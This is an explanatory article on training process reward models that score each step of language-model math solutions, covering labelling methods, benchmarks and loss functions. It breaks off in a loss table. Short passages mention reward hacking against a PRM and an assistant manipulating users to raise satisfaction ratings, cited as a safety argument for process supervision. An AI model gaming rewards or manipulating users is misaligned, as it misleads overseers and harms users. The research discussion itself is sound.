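# Training step-wise reward models for multi-step reasoning and testing them on unseen problems

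## Reward models that score each reasoning step

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution to a problem. The solutions usually come from a large language model, which writes out its reasoning line by line before it states an answer. Language models make mistakes in this reasoning, and an early mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong. Developers use step scores to choose among several solutions, to guide the language model while it is writing a solution, and to train the language model. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but developers have also built PRMs for code, web navigation and medicine. A PRM learns from a limited set of problems and solutions, and it is useful only if its scores are also accurate on new ones.

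### Steps, prefixes and generators

The language model that writes the solutions is called the generator, or the policy in reinforcement learning. A step is one segment of a solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, and the boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to put each step on a new line. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first error. Its twelve generators broke lines very unevenly, so the team had another language model redo the paragraphing before the experts started.

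A prefix is the problem together with all the steps written so far. If the problem is q and the steps are s₁, s₂ and so on, the prefix after step t is (q, s₁, …, sₜ). A process reward model (PRM) typically scores step t from that prefix alone. As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, this makes a PRM suitable for scoring a partial solution before the rest is written.

The running example is a problem that Lightman and colleagues used to illustrate their labelling interface. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The table shows a correct solution and a flawed one, with made-up scores of the kind a good PRM would give.

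| Step | Correct solution | Score | Flawed solution | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.98 | Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.98 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.97 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.96 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.08 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.95 | x = 7 | 0.05 |

The flawed solution goes wrong at step 3, where the generator doubles the 3x but not the 7. Substituting its answer, 7, gives 7/(21 − 7) = 1/2, which is not the required value.

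In practice, scores often don't drop sharply at the first error. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) gives an ordinary PRM's scores for a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 that ends with the answer "5 and 1", although 1 does not satisfy the equation. The first three steps scored 0.916, 0.882 and 0.848. The paper puts the first error at step 4, but the scores fell only gradually from there, and the last line still scored 0.399.

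### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on whether a solution reached the right answer, and it gives the whole solution one score. To build an early ORM, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label.

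Their verifier made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), so an ORM can also produce a running score. An ORM differs from a PRM in its training labels. When an ORM trains on the flawed solution above, the whole solution is labeled "wrong," including its two correct opening steps, and the model has to learn from many other solutions which part was wrong. A PRM trains on a label for each step, in this case "right," "right" and "wrong." Lightman and colleagues call the difficulty of locating the error the credit-assignment problem, and they believe their PRM chose solutions better than their ORM because step labels make this problem easier.

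Outcome labels also miss some errors. Suppose the generator writes 5x = 6x − 7, then makes a second mistake and gets x = 14. The final answer is right, so this solution gets the same outcome label as the correct one. A person labelling the steps would still mark step 3 as wrong.

### Two meanings of a step score

Researchers use step scores for two different quantities. One is correctness: are the steps so far right? Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, defined their PRM labels this way. The other is value, the probability of reaching the right final answer from here:

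v(t) = Pr(final answer is correct | q, s₁, …, sₜ)

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines the score as value. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train for correctness and mention in a footnote that other work sometimes defines process reward models (PRMs) as value estimators. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish the two most firmly, saying that a PRM should evaluate the current step, while a value model predicts what the step will lead to.

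In the fraction problem, the value of a prefix can differ from its correctness. A generator that often checks its answers by substitution may recover from the wrong equation 5x = 6x − 7. It gets x = 7, finds that the fraction equals 1/2 instead of 2/5, goes back and reaches 14. If this happens in six of ten continuations, the prefix has a value of 0.6 but a correctness of 0. A generator that is careless with signs may instead start from the correct equation 5x = 6x − 14 and write x = −14. If it does this in seven of ten continuations, the prefix has a correctness of 1 but a value of 0.3. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both cases as noise in training labels, because a wrong step gets a high reward when the generator later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low one when the generator later fails.

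So a step's value, unlike its correctness, depends on which generator finishes the solution. A reward model that has learned how often one generator recovers from its errors may not score another generator's steps accurately. Labelling steps automatically, by counting how many continuations from each step succeed, measures value, not correctness.

A step can follow validly from an earlier mistake, as step 4 of the flawed solution does when it derives x = 7 from 5x = 6x − 7, and papers differ on whether to count such a step as correct. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a PRM as scoring each step by itself, so a valid step after a mistake still gets full marks. The more common convention counts everything after the first error as wrong, or leaves it unlabelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) justifies this convention on the grounds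 that later steps inherit the error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. That paper therefore labels the prefix. Once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix that contains it is also wrong, so scoring steps for correctness under this convention amounts to finding the first error.

### What the scores are for

Developers use step scores to rank finished solutions, guide search and reward a policy in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups ranking and search as test-time scaling, which means using more computation while a model answers a problem instead of building a larger model.

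**Ranking finished solutions.** The generator writes several complete solutions, and the PRM's scores decide which to keep. Ranking requires one number per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives 0.87 for the correct solution in the table and 0.004 for the flawed one. Taking the lowest step score worked almost as well in their tests. Multiplication makes less sense for value scores, since each one already predicts the final result. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on value-type labels ranked solutions better using only the last step's score.

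A PRM can guide search by scoring solutions before they are complete. After x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, the generator might propose both 5x = 6x − 14 and 5x = 6x − 7 as the next line, and the search program would continue only from the line with the higher score. Beam search keeps several partial solutions and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each round. In early experiments, however, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after each step gave a final-answer error rate 1 to 2% higher than ranking whole solutions.

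In reinforcement learning, an outcome reward arrives once, at the end of a solution, whereas a PRM can reward each step. In one version, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until they reached a final answer. They then trained the generator to imitate the resulting solutions. Training against a PRM can lead to reward hacking, in which the generator learns to write whatever scores well instead of reasoning better. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this happened quickly with a PRM they had trained on human labels. It happened less often and less severely with the PRM they proposed, which needs no labels.

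Ranking has a milder form of the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 candidate solutions per problem and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

### Problem sets and measurements

Four collections of problems recur in this research:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
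- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
- OlympiadBench, from He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*, has 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from Olympiads and the Chinese college entrance exam, in English and Chinese, more than half of them with images.
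- Omni-MATH, from Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Omni-MATH*, has 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, all of them mathematics and all text.

GSM8K and MATH are no longer hard for the best generators. Gao and colleagues cite a score of 94.8% on MATH for OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

Developers divide their problems into three sets. The model learns from labelled solutions to the problems in the training set. Developers use the development set to make choices, such as when to stop training or how low a step must score to count as wrong. They use the test set only for the final measurement, after they have made every choice. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, took 256 problems out of GSM8K's training portion for development, which left 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing.

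Test problems are kept separate from training problems because a model can overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not carry over to new problems. A reward model might learn that solutions to the fraction problem are good when they end in 14. This rule would give excellent scores on the training set but would not help the model judge solutions to other problems. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers did poorly with small training sets because the models fit the correct answers faster than they learned what correct reasoning looks like.

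Best-of-N is one of the two most common measurements. The generator writes N solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them. The result is the percentage of problems for which the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer.

First-error F1, the main measure in ProcessBench, is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of a PRM's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions (a) and its accuracy at passing correct solutions (b). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so a PRM that flags every solution, or none, scores close to zero.

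### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision, on GSM8K. They measured both wrong answers and trace errors, which are solutions with the right final answer and at least one wrong step. In one trace error, a generator wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but got the correct total of 12. They trained one generator by reinforcement learning on final answers alone and another to imitate solutions written by people. With majority voting (taking the most common answer among many samples), the two got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. The trace error rate was 19.8% for the generator trained on final answers and 11.4% for the one trained to imitate people. The human raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

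Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then used the harder MATH problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels that they released as PRM800K. Their PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of the solutions it picked had the correct answer.

On harder problems, a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Among the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open-weight Qwen and Llama models of 2024 and earlier, and stronger models may do better. The benchmark also excludes about 30% of the solutions the experts examined, because they could not agree on them. But the increase with difficulty is large, and it appeared for all the generators.

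Checking the reasoning matters to people who oversee AI systems because a program can easily filter out wrong answers, but a bad argument for a right answer gets through. A student who reads such an argument learns something false. The concern is greater for tasks with no answer key, where overseers must rely mostly on the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded only for results has an incentive to get them by any method that works. For example, an assistant could raise its satisfaction ratings by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Lightman and colleagues likewise argue that rewarding steps that people endorse is safer than rewarding outcomes.

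Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics is a mild test of that argument, because bad reasoning there usually leads to a bad answer, whereas manipulating users can improve a rating. A PRM also scores only the steps a language model writes down, and they caution that these may not match the model's internal computation.

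## Obtaining labels for individual steps

Collections of math problems usually include the final answers, but developers have to label the steps of generated solutions before they can train a PRM on them. They pay people to read the solutions, run a program that continues each solution many times and counts the successes, or ask another language model to judge the steps. Several groups proposed cheaper methods in 2026. Each method produces its own kind of labeling error, which a PRM trained on the labels can learn.

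### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a solution from their generator, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the generator could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. Annotators could therefore mark a true statement as a mistake. The team labelled every step before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect, so one mark was enough to label a whole solution. An annotator who marked step 3 of the flawed fraction solution would produce the labels "right", "right", "wrong", "wrong".

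To make the most of a small budget, the team chose problems that the generator got wrong by majority vote, with three solutions to each. They had a fifth of the solutions labelled twice to check agreement. They then dropped labels from annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

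The same team found a hint that easy problems may not need human step labels. They trained an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) on final answers alone, and its predictions at each step matched the human step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

PRM800K, from Lightman and colleagues, is about eighty times larger. It covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, all written by one generator that the team had fine-tuned from GPT-4. Labellers gave each step one of three marks:

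- Positive: the step is correct and reasonable.
- Negative: the step is incorrect or unreasonable.
- Neutral: the step is ambiguous, for instance because it is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea.

In the fraction problem, a line such as "let's try x = 1" might get a neutral mark. This mark let the team decide later whether to count such steps as right or wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step so that they could make a clean comparison with outcome labels. For a correct solution, outcome and step labels carry the same information, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. Stopping early also limits the labeling work, because without an answer key a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

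*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that the final dataset includes only labellers who passed a screening by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. Up to a quarter of the labels could therefore be wrong, but the actual share may be lower, because many labellers may have done much better than the minimum and some disagreements may concern ambiguous steps.

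### Choosing which solutions people see

A label is of little use if it only confirms what the reward model already predicts. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in each. If it gave high scores to every step of the flawed fraction solution, that solution would go to a labeller because its final answer, 7, is wrong. A solution with two errors that still reached the correct answer, 14, would not qualify. The team retrained the PRM several times during collection, and each time sent labellers only the most convincing wrong-answer solutions from a new batch.

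They could not afford to collect a second dataset without this selection, so they estimated its benefit in a small-scale simulation, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM labelled these solutions, and the team trained new reward models on sets of different sizes. By comparing how fast performance rose with training set size, with and without selection, they estimated that selection made labelling about 2.6 times more data-efficient.

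The 2.6 estimate assumes that people's labels would help in the same way as the large PRM's. The advantage may also have a limit, since the model trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. The team thinks this is because choosing 200 out of 1,000 leaves little room to be selective. They also tried retraining the small selecting model between rounds, as they had when collecting human labels, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. The 2.6 estimate is therefore evidence only for selection without repeated retraining.

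Selection also skews the data. PRM800K contains so many wrong answers that Lightman and colleagues considered it unsuitable for training an ORM by itself.

### Monte Carlo labels

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by random sampling. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to step labels in Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset from 2024 that needs no human labellers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

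1. Take a problem with a known final answer, and a solution that a generator wrote.
2. Cut the solution off after step t, which leaves a prefix.
3. Have a language model write k different continuations from that prefix, each ending in a final answer.
4. Compare each final answer with the known one, and compute the fraction that are right.
5. Turn the fraction into a label for step t, and repeat from the second stage for the next step.

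Math-Shepherd uses a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation from a step reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. A similar method called MiPS uses a soft label, which is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. If three of eight continuations do, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

The method replaces labellers with a large amount of computing time. A solution with M steps needs k × M continuations, where k is the number run from each step. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. If the solutions averaged only five steps, that would be at least 120 million continuations.

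Because these labels measure value, a wrong step can be labeled "correct" if the generator still reaches the right answer. Under the rule "correct if any continuation succeeds", a step is labeled "wrong" only when all k continuations fail. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The table gives the results for 8 and 32 continuations.

| Success rate of one continuation | Labelled wrong (k = 8) | Labelled correct (k = 8) | Labelled correct (k = 32) |
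| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

Suppose a step is correct but the problem is hard, so only 10% of continuations succeed. With eight continuations, the rule labels the step wrong with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. If a step is wrong but 5% of continuations still reach the right answer, the rule labels it correct with probability 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34, again with eight continuations. With 32 continuations, the rule nearly always labels the correct step correct, but it also labels the wrong one correct four times in five. Sampling more continuations therefore doesn't make the hard labels converge on correctness.

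Small error rates also add up over a long solution. If a correct solution has ten steps and continuations from each succeed 30% of the time, the chance that at least one step is mislabeled as wrong is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%. Hard problems have low success rates, so their labels are the noisiest. Luo and colleagues reduced this noise by dropping questions that were too hard or too easy for their generator.

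Zhang and colleagues varied the share of continuations that must succeed for a step to count as correct, trying thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million training samples. Results got worse as the threshold rose, both in locating errors and in choosing among solutions, so they recommend counting a step as wrong only if every continuation fails. This may be because a strict rule rejects many correct steps on hard problems. For example, a correct step with a 30% success rate fails to reach four successes out of eight about 81% of the time.

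### Finding the first error with fewer continuations

Luo and colleagues, at Google, developed OmegaPRM, a variant that requires fewer continuations. Because a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, OmegaPRM finds that error by binary search. The program takes a solution with a wrong final answer, cuts it in the middle and samples continuations from there. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until only a piece about one step long remains. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds instead of 16, or 32 continuations instead of 128 when k is 8.

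OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations instead of throwing them away. Each one is a new solution to the same problem, which the program can search for errors in turn. The results form a tree, with the problem at the root and alternative steps branching off from shared prefixes. To decide which continuation to search next, the program gives each a rating:

Q = α^(1 − MC) × β^(length/L)

MC is the fraction of continuations from the same prefix that succeeded, length is the number of tokens in the continuation, and the team set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. The program looks for continuations that failed although most others from the same prefix succeeded, an idea Luo and colleagues borrowed from Lightman and colleagues' use of convincing wrong answers. For example, a wrong continuation of 250 tokens is rated 0.87 if seven of the eight continuations from its prefix succeeded, and 0.52 if only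 one did. The program adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited and stops after 100 searches per problem.

With the same computing budget, the step-by-step method produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels and tested it by weighted majority voting, in which each of 64 solutions votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its PRM score. On 500 MATH problems, Google's Gemini Pro got 69.4% right with this PRM, compared with 67.6% with one trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with one trained on labels the team had made by the Math-Shepherd method. Majority voting without a reward model also reached 67.2%, so the PRM accounts for only about two points of the rise from 51% that Luo and colleagues report.

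The search depends on the labels being right at every cut. If the first half of a solution is correct but all eight continuations from the middle fail, the program then searches that half for an error that isn't there. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain noise and say its precise effect on the PRM is uncertain. Like Math-Shepherd, the method needs a known answer to every problem, which rules out open-ended tasks.

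*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) criticises Monte Carlo pipelines for sampling the same number of continuations from every step. If a pipeline samples eight continuations from a step where 90% succeed, the first two almost always include a success, and the other six then add nothing to a hard label. A soft label for a step with a success rate near one half could benefit from many more than eight.

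### Judgements by a language model

A language model can also read a solution and label each step as correct or incorrect, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge needs only the problem, the solution and instructions, not the known answer. It writes one assessment instead of dozens of continuations. Its labels measure correctness rather than value, because it assesses the content of each step.

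An LLM judge tends to overlook mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as the judge. On ProcessBench, it accepted more than 90% of the correct solutions in each of the four problem sets, but it located the first error in only 63% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 37% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A PRM trained on these judgements will learn from many wrong steps labelled "correct".

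Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels by training four seven-billion-parameter PRMs from the same starting model. The table gives first-error F1, averaged over the four problem sets in ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Average first-error F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (their own) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a language model | 860,000 | 46.5 |
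| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

Human labels did best with the least data. The fairest comparison is between the team's own Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions, and the judge's labels did better by 6.4 points. The human labels, from PRM800K, cover different solutions from another generator. Lightman and colleagues had selected those solutions for being hard to mark, so some of PRM800K's advantage may come from this selection rather than from the human labelling.

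ProcessBench also suits some labels better than others. It tests correctness, which people and judges try to label, whereas Monte Carlo labels estimate value. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the PRMs to choose among eight solutions, the one trained on their own Monte Carlo labels did slightly better than the others. The score of 46.5 also reflects labels from a single 2024 judge. Zhang and colleagues tested that model as a judge on ProcessBench, where it averaged 61.2, while OpenAI's o1-mini, from the same year, averaged 87.9. Labels from a stronger judge might well have changed the ranking.

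### Keeping only the labels that agree

Labelling steps by continuations and labelling them with a judge lead to different mistakes. A judge may miss a sign error that ruins every continuation, but it may also recognise a correct step from which the generator happens to fail eight times. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in what they call consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. The flawed fraction solution, for example, would be dropped if the continuations placed its first error at step 3 and the judge placed it at step 4.

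About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained after filtering. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judgements. Filtering doesn't reduce labelling costs, since the developers pay for both methods and discard most of the results. It probably also removes difficult solutions more often than easy ones, because both methods are less reliable on them.

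The team then used consensus filtering to build the training data for a PRM they released, again with seven billion parameters. Its average first-error F1 is 73.5, well above the 56.5 they got from human labels and the 61.2 of the judge that helped label its data, even though the judge is ten times larger. This suggests that the filter kept many of the judge's mistakes out of the training data, so the PRM did not learn them.

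### Hard and soft labels

A soft label keeps information that a hard label discards. Eight successes out of eight and one out of eight give the same hard label, although the second prefix is much more likely to contain a mistake. On a small test set of steps from MATH problems, Luo and colleagues' PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones.

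Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, but only after filtering. On three million unfiltered samples, hard and soft labels gave similar results, which the team attributes to noise that hid any difference. On the 1.5 million samples left after consensus filtering, hard labels did substantially better at both finding errors and choosing solutions. The team gives two reasons. First, a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step trains the PRM to score correct steps too low. Second, eight continuations give a crude estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18.

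The two findings may be compatible, because a soft label better estimates a step's value, while a hard label confirmed by a judge is closer to a measure of its correctness. Zhang and colleagues tested against human marks, which favours labels of correctness. If Luo and colleagues derived their test labels from continuations, their test favoured soft labels. Developers who have only Monte Carlo labels therefore have little reason to prefer hard ones, but those who can filter their labels with a judge do have a reason.

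People can also assign labels with more than two levels. Pisano and Navigli kept the neutral marks in PRM800K as a separate level and trained a PRM to predict a number instead of a class. Its average first-error F1 was 60.6, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that treats neutral steps as correct. These levels describe the step itself and not its chances of success, so they avoid Zhang and colleagues' first objection.

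### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky and colleagues train their unsupervised PRM without human labels, continuations or known answers. They insert a plus sign after each step that is supposed to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and read off the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is:

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + log p⁺(1) + … + log p⁺(j − 1)

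Here p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. Suppose the model's probabilities of a plus after the four steps of the flawed fraction solution are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The probability that step 3 is the first error is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57. The probability that there is no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15, so the method selects step 3 as the first error.

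Up to this point the method is a form of model judgement. Gadetsky and colleagues add joint scoring, in which the model reads several marked solutions in a row and can use the earlier ones as examples for the later ones. They train the PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions that get a high joint score. The joint score can become high simply because every solution in a batch has its error at the same position, so the team added a correction for this.

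They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both to compute the scores and as the base model for the PRM. First-error F1, averaged over ProcessBench, was about 48, compared with 37 when the same model judged each solution separately. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, against 4.25 hours for a PRM with human labels. They concede that the method may find errors less accurately than the best supervised PRMs, and it needs a model that can already judge steps fairly well.

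The experiment also relied indirectly on human labels. Its training solutions come from PRM800K. The team ignored that dataset's labels, but Lightman and colleagues had selected the solutions using known answers and a PRM trained on human labels. Solutions sampled at random might give weaker results.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do use the known answer, but they replace the continuations with a calculation. They ask how much a step raises the model's probability of the right answer, and subtract how much it raises the probability of wrong ones. For a problem q, a step s, the right answer A and M wrong answers B₁ to B_M, the reward is:

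r = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [log p(Bₘ | q, s) − log p(Bₘ | q)]

Suppose the model starts the fraction problem with a probability of 0.2 for the correct answer, 14, and 0.1 for the only wrong answer used, 7. If the correct equation 5x = 6x − 14 changes these to 0.6 and 0.05, the reward is log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79. If the wrong equation 5x = 6x − 7 changes them to 0.1 and 0.5, the reward is log 0.5 − log 5 = −2.30. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers, average over several wordings of the prompt and convert the result to a soft label between 0 and 1.

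The wrong answers are essential to the formula. The team measured how often a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The result was 0.765 with both parts of the formula, but 0.419 with the right answer alone. A misleading step can apparently also make the right answer more probable, for instance by making any number of that kind more probable.

The method takes little compute because the model only calculates the probabilities of given answers and doesn't write anything new for each step. It took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than writing eight continuations per step. The average first-error F1 rose from 27.7 with Monte Carlo labels to 34.6 with this method. Both F1 scores are low, partly because the team trained a small model on only 80,000 solutions. The team also picked the score threshold that gave the best F1 on each test set,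 which raises the scores of every method compared.

The formula is weak on early steps. A step like "Call the numerator x" is correct but hardly changes the probability of any answer, so its reward is mostly noise. The best version of the method, with an F1 of 36.8, uses continuations for the first step and the formula for the rest, and still cuts the time by 70%.

### Labels from planning problems

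Pisano and Navigli avoid the uncertainty about labels by using planning problems, for which a program can determine the labels. In these problems, an agent has to get from a starting state to a goal by a series of permitted actions. Examples are the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. Each action is one reasoning step. At each state, their program samples several actions, labels them, translates them into English and then takes the best one. It sorts the actions into five levels using a planner, a second program that finds the shortest route to the goal from any state.

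| Type of action | Meaning | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-executable | The rules forbid it in this state | 0 |
| Dead end | The goal becomes unreachable | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The best plan now has to return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Permitted, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

Each step's label combines correctness and value on a five-level scale. A label of 0 means the action breaks the rules, and the other four levels grade how much a legal action helps. For example, pushing a Sokoban box into an unmarked corner gets 0.25 because the player can never get it out. Unlike a Monte Carlo label, the grade doesn't depend on which generator finishes the solution.

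The program produced almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains, on ordinary processors and without a language model. The steps are written from fixed templates and their English sounds unnatural, so Pisano and Navigli add them to existing training sets instead of using them alone. The benefit was largest where the existing labels were weakest. Average first-error F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.0 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, from 60.6 to 62.9 for one trained on PRM800K, and from 73.5 to 73.6 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released. The enlarged training sets contain more data as well as more exact labels, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training.

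The method works only for problems that developers can write in a formal planning language and keep fairly small. The planner could handle longer problems, but Pisano and Navigli excluded those with very long plans because PRMs have trouble learning from them. The labels are unevenly spread, with few at 0.25 or 0.75. Dead ends are rare because problems in several of the domains remain solvable from almost any state.

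## Training a model to classify steps

Once the steps are labeled, training a PRM is an ordinary classification problem in which the model reads a prefix and predicts the label of its last step. Most PRMs follow the same recipe with small variations. Newer designs link the scores of different steps, have the model write out a check before predicting the label, or train on final answers instead of step labels.

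### The standard recipe

Developers usually start from a language model that is already good at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Training then works as follows:

1. Split each solution into steps, for instance at blank lines, and choose a token that marks the end of each step. Zhang and colleagues use the step's own last token, while Gadetsky and colleagues insert a special marker.
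2. Run the problem and solution through the model. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point.
3. Convert the hidden state at the end of each step into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the scores with the labels and adjust the model's weights to bring them closer.

These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of step 3 contains no information from step 4. A single pass over a solution therefore scores every prefix.

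Zhang and colleagues masked the steps after the first error, meaning that those steps don't count towards the training loss. They did this because the validity of later steps no longer matters and might confuse the model. For the flawed fraction solution, the loss covers steps 1 to 3 but not step 4.

Masking makes the labels imbalanced, because a flawed solution supplies only one "wrong" label. If all solutions have four steps, and half are correct while the other half go wrong at step 3, the training data has six "right" labels for every "wrong" one. The PRM also never trains on steps that follow a mistake, so its scores for those steps are less trustworthy.

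### A label token or a scalar head

The last layer of a language model, called its head, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One way to get a step score is to keep this head and train the model to predict a label token, such as "Yes" or "No", after each step. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The other way is to replace the head with a scalar head, a small new network that outputs a single number. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from two linear layers.

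The two designs are mathematically close. If z₁ and z₀ are the head's raw outputs for "Yes" and "No", the score is σ(z₁ − z₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A scalar head's output usually goes through the same function. The main difference is where training begins. A language model has already been trained to predict words like "Yes" in context, whereas a scalar head starts from random weights. This should give label tokens an advantage when labelled data is scarce, but only if the tokens are familiar words. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) kept the language model's head but added two new tokens for positive and negative labels, whose meaning the model had to learn.

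A scalar head is convenient for graded labels because it can predict any number. A model that keeps its original head can still write text, so it can explain its classifications.

### The loss

The usual loss for right-or-wrong labels is binary cross-entropy. If qₜ is the score for step t, yₜ is its label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and n is the number of labelled steps, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yₜ log qₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − qₜ)]

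Only one of the two terms matters for each step, because the other is multiplied by zero. Suppose a partly trained PRM scores the first three steps of the flawed fraction solution 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20.

| Step | Label | Score | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −log 0.98 = 0.020 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | −log 0.95 = 0.051 |
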